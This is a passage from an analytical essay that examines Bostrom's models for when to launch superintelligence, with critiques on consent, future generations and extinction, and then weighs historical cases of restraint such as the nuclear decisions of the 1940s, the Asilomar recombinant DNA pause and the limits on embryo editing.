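The surgery comparison also leaves out that people would want different launch dates, and only one can be chosen. Suppose one person has pancreatic cancer and a year to live, while another is young and healthy and can expect 60 more years. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then under Bostrom's formula the patient should accept a risk of up to 90%, while the young person should wait until the risk falls to 13%. If the risk is 50% today, the patient should want to launch now and the young person should want to wait nearly 13 years.

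Bostrom notes that many ethical theories give extra weight to people who are badly off. Sick, old and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so these theories favour an earlier launch. But surgeons also ask for consent, and Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention it. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom proposes consent from a solid majority of the world's population. In a forum reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said one can work out what a choice would do for people without deciding who should make it. That reasonably defends the calculation but leaves open whether anyone would have the right to act on the result.

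### People who do not exist yet

All of these models count only people who are alive now. They give no weight to the later generations who would never exist if a launch went wrong, a loss that has no equivalent when surgery kills one patient. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that living people themselves want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

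Bostrom replies there that this is one moral view among several and not the one Bostrom would endorse after weighing everything. Bostrom adds that governments do much more for their present citizens than for people in future millennia. The second commenter answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Even a little concern for later generations changes the results a lot. The commenter who found the error in Bostrom's table reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and research that cuts it by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to 6%. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case.

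Bostrom took nearly the opposite position in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts all the people who could ever live. He argued that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of a thousand years would lose a millionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a million.

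The main drawback of waiting, on this view, is that something else might wipe out humanity first. Suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk from AI each year. If the 0.1% replaces the death rate in Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI falls to 0.9%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years.

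Some people reject such long-term reasoning altogether. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that only short-term consequences are predictable "with any meaningful degree of reliability", so society should be very reluctant to impose large, definite harms on living people for speculative benefits. This is a good argument against relying on detailed predictions about the distant future, but a weaker one against concern about extinction, because extinction would predictably leave no people in the future. Haggstrom is uneasy both about rejecting long-term reasoning entirely and about taking it to extremes. Long before criticising the 2026 paper, Haggstrom warned politicians not to take literally Bostrom's claim that tiny reductions in the risk of extinction are worth more than millions of lives.

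### A certain loss of 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in these models can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. A commenter imagined a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch would be worthwhile under the simplest model. Most people would find this horrifying. Yet for anyone who cares at all about later generations, it is better than a 97% chance of killing everybody, because the survivors could have children.

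Bostrom answered that the simple model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between picking people to kill and letting a technology develop, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The commenter replied that the problem remains in the later models, with smaller numbers. The commenter is right, because a launch at a 21% risk has the same expected number of deaths as killing 21% of people for certain. Bostrom's distinctions may explain why the two cases feel different, but they don't reduce the expected number of deaths.

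### What if lives are not so long, or not for everyone?

Bostrom admits he picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. But once the model discounts future years at 3%, a longer lifespan hardly changes the result. A lifespan of a billion years would raise the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 44% to only 45%. A much shorter one would have a larger effect, and the limit would fall to 15% if a superintelligence offered 60 years.

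The average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. If only 3,000 billionaires received the treatments and each lived for 1,400 years, the world's average lifespan would rise by less than five hours. Some outcomes would also be worse than death. One commenter fears that a few powerful people could use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models don't include such outcomes, because every launch in them ends either in death or in a longer life at least as good as today's. A chance of such an outcome would justify longer waits if waiting made it less likely.

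### When the benefit is wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries the same risk of human extinction every year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units, doubling that income adds half a unit, and AI would make everyone 100 times richer, which is between six and seven doublings. If each doubling adds half a unit, a year of life will be worth 8.3 units, and a one-off risk of death of up to about 40% is worth taking. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, all the doublings together add less than one unit. A year of life will then be worth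 just under 6 units, and the highest acceptable risk is about 17%.

Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, because each one is another year to enjoy everything else. If the AI also doubled lifespans, the 17% would rise to 58%. Jones likewise finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI reduces deaths. The strongest case for accepting danger therefore comes from medicine rather than wealth, and limited AI has already had some success in medicine.

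### If disaster is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want a superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with help from a team of genetically enhanced geniuses.

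Bostrom's models contradict them less than one might expect. At a starting risk of 99%, the optimal wait in the simple timing model is 16 years if research removes 10% of the risk a year and 36 years if it removes 1%. With a discount rate of 3%, the second wait becomes 97 years. So someone who shares their view of the danger and expects safety research to be slow should support a very long ban, even if they care only about people alive today. On the same model, someone who puts the risk at 5% should hardly wait at all. Calculating the benefits can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how likely the system is to kill people.

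### Which assumptions decide the answer?

The next table starts from a 20% risk and research that removes 10% of it each year. Each row changes the assumptions of Bostrom's simple timing model in one way, except where noted.

| Change | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 8 months |
| Superintelligence makes people immortal | 19% | 5 months |
| Limited AI already gives people 50 years | 15% | 2.5 years |
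| Superintelligence gives people 60 years, not 1,400 | 6% | 11 years |
| Both of the previous two changes | 3% | 19 years |
| People die at today's actual rate | 6% | 11 years |
| Only human extinction counts, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk a year | 0.9% | 29 years |

Once the benefits are very large, making them larger has almost no effect on how much risk or delay they would justify. The answer depends far more on whether limited AI could provide much of the same benefit, how many people would die during a delay, and whether humanity's survival counts for more than the survival of the people now alive.

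How much the last question matters depends on how fast safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If research removed 90% of the risk each year, someone who cared only about living people would wait 1.3 years and someone who cared only about extinction would wait 2.7 years, so they could probably agree on a date. If it removed 1% a year, the first person would launch immediately and the second would wait 79 years.

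## Why have societies been reluctant to limit powerful technologies?

In Bostrom's models, somebody can decide when to launch a dangerous technology. A few dozen American officials and scientists made such decisions about nuclear weapons between 1944 and 1950, and many of them wrote down their reasons. Those who sought limits all failed. Some wanted to hold back the atomic bomb once the threat from Germany had gone. Others tried to put atomic energy under international control in 1946, or to stop the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

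### The atomic bomb after Germany's defeat

The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary calls this letter "the mother of all warnings" about a new technology, but adds that Germany never made a sustained effort to build the bomb.

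By late 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, had good evidence that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls asking to leave because his only reason for being there had gone. He had been shocked that March when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Security officers accused Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He disproved the charge, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not start a debate. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

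Rotblat wondered why others who had joined out of fear of Germany stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they said so. As he remembered it, most of the scientists had no moral doubts and left the decision to other people. Rotblat wrote this 40 years later and disagreed with the people he described, so his account is better evidence that these motives existed than of how common each was.

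Szilard, who had helped start the project, now tried to limit what it produced. In a covering letter to colleagues, Szilard (1945) pointed out that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence. On 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, he and 69 others at the project's Chicago laboratory signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They asked Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, but they did not ask him to give it up. They warned that the first nation to use it might be "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", with rival powers able to destroy each other's cities without warning.

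A panel of four senior project scientists had already advised the government in June that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the *Szilard Petition* before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to it. Officials later listed the signers, marking each as "Important" or "Not Important" and recording when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that the lists were probably for retaliation.

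### The Baruch Plan

An agreement to give up nuclear weapons would have been easiest just after the Second World War. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that even in 1947 the United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs and no other country had any. The public had seen what the bomb could do to a city. But many people hoped that atomic energy would bring cheap electricity and new medicines, so supporters of international control rejected a simple ban on the technology.

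A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, worked out a detailed scheme for the State Department in March 1946. They thought inspections alone would not stop countries from cheating, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries would keep their own power stations, using "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be impossible to turn into a bomb, though denaturing turned out not to work. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would gain too much if the agreement collapsed.

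Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan, and Baruch made it tougher. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the United Nations on 14 June, proposed that the authority first survey the world's uranium and thorium, then take over dangerous activities in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the whole system was working and punishments were in place. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

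Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. According to a history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, measures to check compliance would come afterwards. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

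Each country's plan required the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to reveal their uranium deposits while the Americans still had bombs and could withdraw. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that it asked the Soviets to give up their only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they could check whether the Soviets were making any.

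Inspections caused a similar problem. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have found the sites that American planes would need to bomb. The Soviets had reason to worry, since several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Baruch, meanwhile, spent much of his effort on the veto, though it probably made no practical difference. Other countries could threaten war against a country that broke the treaty whether or not it had a veto.

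Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to take these risks. Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved adding international inspections to the Soviet proposal, but the historian David Holloway, writing in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

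In Washington, many officials thought the American atomic monopoly would last for years and would help them in negotiations. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

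Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would not have saved the plan, and that it could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two countries having equal forces. That seems right, given how committed Stalin was, but they also warn against drawing too much from a single case.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to argue about whether to build a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "super". An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, so the design sets no upper limit on the bomb's power.

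The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the super. Oppenheimer chaired their meeting on 29 and 30 October 1949. All eight members present opposed the effort, although they gave it a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They objected because the bomb's main purpose would be to destroy an area so large that it would inevitably contain huge numbers of civilians. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they recommended studying how to make more bomb material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield.

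The committee also pointed out that nobody could find out whether the super worked without building and exploding one. Developers might likewise be unable to find out at what level of intelligence an AI becomes dangerous without building a dangerous one.

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the bomb. They argued that building it would not stop the Soviets from doing the same, that the existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with, and that the United States could set an example by holding back. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon more harshly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to make the commitment depend on the Soviet response. They suggested inviting every country to make the same pledge. They thought the United States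 would probably detect a test by a country that cheated, even without inspectors.

The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission were divided too. David Lilienthal's memorandum to President Truman (1949) records that he, as chairman, and two colleagues recommended against building the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets in secret, and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean argued that publicly giving up the bomb would hand the Soviets a potential monopoly.

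The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, said it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, wrote that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to be moved by moral arguments, and that the Soviets might already be well ahead.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, saw a tension in the scientists' case against the hydrogen bomb. They called it uniquely terrible, yet said that ordinary atomic bombs could do its job. In a letter to President Truman, he calculated that matching one hydrogen bomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take 143 atomic bombs. The United States had somewhat more than 100 atomic bombs in 1949, so its whole stockpile might have done little more damage than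 one very large hydrogen bomb.

But McMahon's figures also support the case against the super. They imply that each atomic bomb could destroy about 7 square miles, so 17 or 18 would have been enough for Moscow, which covered about 120. McMahon conceded that only two or three Soviet cities were said to be large enough to need a super. He answered that a super could miss by ten miles and still work, and that using a few on cities would free the atomic bombs for other targets.

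On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work would continue on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, he gave a narrower order, for the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible. An earlier document quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* had raised the question of whether such a study would prejudge the larger decision about what to do with the result. It more or less had to, because the only way to prove the weapon feasible was to build one that worked. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

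### What drove the decisions?

Fear of a rival explains much of what happened in 1946 and 1949 but less of what happened in 1945. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany, its original rival, was out of the race, so fear can start a project that people then continue for other reasons. Americans also misjudged their rivals. They overestimated Germany and so raced against a country that was making little progress toward a bomb. They then underestimated the Soviet Union, which by McMahon's account got the bomb three years sooner than they expected, and this made an agreement seem less urgent in 1946 than it was.

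Another common explanation is that a technology's benefits are visible while its harms are uncertain. This fits the atomic bomb in 1945, when the benefit was an early end to the war and the harm was an arms race some years away. It also fits 1946, when most policymakers were looking no more than about a decade ahead. It does not fit the hydrogen bomb very well, because Truman went ahead even though advisers could say how many square miles it would destroy and nobody knew whether it would work or add much to American strength.

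One feared harm proved smaller on closer study. The commission had warned that perhaps ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but two weeks later Strauss reported that it would take many hundreds. Visible benefits may matter more in decisions about AI than they did in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already a major economic technology, while the commercial value of atomic energy was still unclear then.

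Money and careers had some influence. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and Groves supported publishing an official account of it in August 1945 partly to justify the expense. This doesn't show that the cost determined the decision to use the bomb. McMahon estimated that the hydrogen bomb would cost only $200 million to $300 million, and little of that had been spent when Truman decided to develop it. But McMahon also asked what Los Alamos would work on after a few years if it didn't develop the hydrogen bomb, which suggests that keeping a weapons laboratory busy can become a reason to build weapons.

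If Rotblat was right, scientific curiosity kept people at Los Alamos in 1944. But curiosity can't explain why the Baruch Plan failed, since many atomic scientists were campaigning for international control. In 1949 the scientists who understood the hydrogen bomb best were among its main opponents. Some of them changed their minds in 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and build it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works.

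### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a more general reason why societies act too late. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they can see the harm, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

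The World Wide Web fits the pattern. Zachary describes how enthusiasm for the web was so strong in the 1990s that American laws largely freed companies from taxes and from liability for what appeared on their sites. Legislators could easily have written stricter rules at the time, but few foresaw the scale of online fraud or surveillance. Now that the harms are clear, such rules are harder to write because billions of people and much of the economy depend on these companies.

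Nuclear weapons fit this pattern much less well. By 1946 people knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, and hardly anyone depended on the technology yet. In 1949 U.S. government advisers predicted that a hydrogen bomb would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb, and the first device was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Control still failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, a problem that better forecasting would not have solved.

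Collingridge did not expect forecasts to solve the problem either, and he recommended choices that people can easily correct later. Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, had made a similar argument in 1949, saying that a decision not to build the hydrogen bomb would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Strauss replied that reversing a public promise during a crisis might look like a sign of hostile intent. Both had a point, because Smyth was talking about a laboratory's plans, which can change quietly, whereas a president cannot quietly take back the kind of promise Strauss meant.

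### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the debate in 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large factories, but he thought a small group might one day misuse these newer technologies with little more than knowledge. The technologies' products might also copy themselves, so one mistake could spread. He called for "relinquishment", giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Countries would verify compliance much as they do for weapons treaties, and scientists would promise not to work on the most dangerous projects.

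The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the knowledge Joy wanted to give up was also the knowledge people needed to cure diseases and defend themselves. He argued that only a totalitarian government could enforce a broad ban, and that even then the work would continue in secret, among the people least likely to be careful. But he accepted narrow bans, such as one on machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

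John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, objected that Joy had extrapolated from the technology alone and ignored the ways society slows or redirects it. Genetically modified food, for example, had looked unstoppable until consumers in Europe turned against it.

Self-copying machines have not overrun anything so far, and a broad ban on genetic research in 2000 might have prevented the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. This supports Kurzweil's case against broad bans, but it is weaker evidence against narrow ones. Deciding in advance what a narrow ban should cover is also hard. The planners of 1946 tried to separate safe nuclear fuel from dangerous fuel and got the chemistry wrong, even with advice from some of the world's best physicists.

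### Benefits nobody can foresee

Opponents of early limits often argue that new technologies bring benefits nobody predicted. The scientists saw no peaceful use for the hydrogen bomb, but McMahon said he knew of no research that had ever failed to increase people's ability to put nature to constructive use.

He was barely right about the bomb. Chemists found two new elements in the debris of the 1952 test, but the United States later spent years trying to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, and gave up without a commercial success. His argument works much better for nuclear science as a whole. Rotblat spent the rest of his academic career on its medical uses, and doctors now use radioactive tracers in tens of millions of scans a year. Unforeseen benefits are therefore a good reason not to stop a whole field of research, but a weaker reason to build a particular weapon.

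People also remember the surprising benefits of past technologies but can't list those of technologies that nobody developed. That can lead them to underestimate the benefits lost to limits. But unforeseen harms are just as possible. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, in the Pacific, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because the designers had misjudged how one ingredient would behave. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

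### Is a powerful technology inevitable?

The Joint Chiefs claimed that American restraint would not stop others from developing the hydrogen bomb, an early example of an argument that people still use. OpenAI and Anthropic used it in December 2026 to oppose slowing cryptography research.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can help make it so. Suppose two countries would each prefer a world without a weapon, but each is sure that the other will build it. Both then build it, and each takes the other's programme as proof that it was right. Zachary thinks warnings can start this process, as Einstein's letter did, if people assume that the only defence against a technology is to master it first. He quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that even if technology doesn't drive history, it matters that influential people believe it does.

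However, the belief may be correct whatever anyone does about it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have gone ahead anyway and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was in a much better position to know than the advisers in Washington, so his testimony is strong evidence that the United States could not have led by example in 1949.

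It is weaker evidence that the United States had to build the bomb at once. People often use the claim that somebody will build a technology eventually to support the different claim that somebody will build it within three years whatever we do. Even when a technology is certain to arrive, delaying it can be worthwhile, as in Bostrom's models. And some technologies that looked inevitable have not arrived, because societies held them back.

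### When was reluctance justified?

The planners of 1946 were right not to ban atomic research altogether, since its medical uses alone have helped many people. The Americans were probably also right to reject Gromyko's plan. Stalin was already building a bomb, and without inspections the United States might have destroyed its own weapons while he finished his.

The hydrogen bomb is a harder case. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb more than 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With bombs like that, it could have threatened terrible retaliation even if the Soviets had built a hydrogen bomb first. But the advisers doubted that the Soviets would have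 a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and the Soviets had one in about six years.

Fermi and Rabi's conditional pledge might have been the best option, because the United States would have given up little by offering it. McMahon objected that nobody could trust a promise without inspections, and that a Soviet test might leave no distinctive trace. American instruments did pick up debris from the Soviet test of 1953. But a test would have revealed cheating only late, and the United States would then have needed several years to catch up.

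Refusing limits led to the arms race that Szilard's petition had predicted. The combined American and Soviet arsenal grew from more than 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and defenders of the arsenals credit deterrence for that. Critics point to false alarms and other near misses, and say that the world has also been lucky. Deterrence and luck may both have helped, but we can't tell from a single history how much each contributed.

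## When have societies held a technology back, and what did it cost?

Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States never built it. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, lists it in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) among many technologies that people delayed or gave up. In a forum comment, Maas said the collection had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

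### How common is restraint?

Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most of them stopped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens because they remember weapons that were built better than weapons that weren't. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

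Sometimes that assumption is right. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. But the batteries of the time stored very little energy for their weight, which would have hurt sales even if buyers hadn't seen petrol cars as more masculine. Maas accepts that many projects ended because they looked unworkable, expensive or redundant, and that people stopped mainly because of risks, treaties or public pressure in only "a few cases". So the 160 cases can't all be counted as people giving up something valuable for safety.

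The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harms that would have fallen on others. The group has investigated three:

- **Geoengineering**, which here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has stopped even small experiments.
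- **Nuclear power**, which some countries have banned or regulated so heavily that few companies build it.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month.

These estimates are very rough. For the challenge trials, the text of AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* mentions "many thousands of lives", but its table gives a figure between 100,000 and a million. The group's main doubt is about who had an incentive to run the trials. An earlier vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer would have sold about as many doses either way. Because most of the gains would have gone to others, the trials were easier to forgo.

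### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to genes from a bacterium. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object that the combined genes might spread cancer if they got into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule this out and put off that part of the work.

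Within two years other scientists had found an easy way to put foreign genes into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied.

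The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to end it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a disorderly meeting. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without adopting the detailed restrictions under discussion. Lawyers warned about lawsuits and said the government might write the rules if the scientists did not. On the last morning nearly everyone voted to resume work with safeguards, and four or five people voted against the final statement.

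The scientists faced the same difficulty as the advisers on the hydrogen bomb, because the experiments that might be dangerous were also the ones that would show whether they were. They solved it by requiring stricter containment for riskier experiments. Under the rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976, the safest experiments needed only ordinary good laboratory practice, known as P1. At P3, the whole laboratory had to be under negative pressure so that air flowed in. P4 added airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. A second scale covered the bacteria, and for riskier work researchers had to use strains so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

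This let scientists learn about the danger without being fully exposed to it, and amend the rules as they learned. The NIH also paid for most of the research, so it could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules.

The rules slowed some researchers down. Watson complained that they put work with human DNA in the highest risk category, where almost no one in basic research could do it. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard was trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that Gilbert had spent the past year in a borrowed P3 laboratory at MIT because Harvard's was not ready. The team needed a P4 laboratory to work with the human gene. In an interview on the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert describes flying to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, with a laboratory packed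 in a kit. The team worked there for a month but failed to get bacteria to produce human insulin.

Its rival Genentech succeeded in August 1978. Genentech had built its insulin genes chemically instead of copying them from human cells, and Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* notes that Harvard's method faced tighter legal restrictions. The rules therefore helped influence who succeeded first, but they may not have delayed the result by much.

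The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the application for human insulin in May 1982 and approved it in October, according to the agency's historian Junod (2007). A former FDA reviewer, writing for the Cato Institute, points out that approval of new drugs took 30.5 months on average at the time. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a few months' delay would have done most of them little harm.

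Growth hormone, by contrast, came from the pituitary glands of corpses before the bacterial version was available, and some batches carried Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The United States withdrew the natural hormone in May 1985. France kept using it for longer and, according to Junod, reported 74 cases of the disease, compared with 33 in the much larger United States. If the pause and the rules delayed the safer hormone, they may have contributed to some of these deaths, but nobody seems to have estimated how many.

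In hindsight, the precautions probably prevented very little harm. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented hazard to public health. Berg thinks the main gain was public trust, which kept Congress from passing restrictive laws. That may be too optimistic, since Fredrickson describes about five years of bitter argument after Asilomar, with town meetings, draft bills and lawsuits. Still, a short pause followed by rules that people could relax was a small burden, given that nobody could measure the danger in 1974.

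Berg doubts that the method would work as well for later disputes. In 1975 the scientists raised the alarm themselves, before large commercial interests or settled opposition had formed. They also left biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

### Editing human embryos

Gene editing of embryos, also called germline editing, is one of the subjects Asilomar left out. A change to an embryo's DNA affects nearly every cell of the resulting person, including eggs or sperm, so that person's children can inherit it. In December 2015, three years after the editing tool CRISPR made such changes practical, an international summit in Washington concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Many countries had already banned this. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist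 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited this and none explicitly allowed it.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing the sperm, so the editing put the twins at risk for little benefit. The edits did not match the natural variant that protects some people from HIV, and some of the girls' cells may not carry them.

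Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, the health ministry called it premature, and he did not go ahead.

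The norm survived, but it did not stop He Jiankui, the first person determined to break it. Other scientists knew about his plans, and none raised the alarm publicly. The world found out mainly because he wanted credit, and a clinic that wanted only paying customers might have kept its work secret.

This restraint has done little harm so far. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that patients treated with gene editing can still pass their mutations to their children. But most couples at risk can have a clinic test several embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing embryos would matter most to the few couples who cannot produce an unaffected one.

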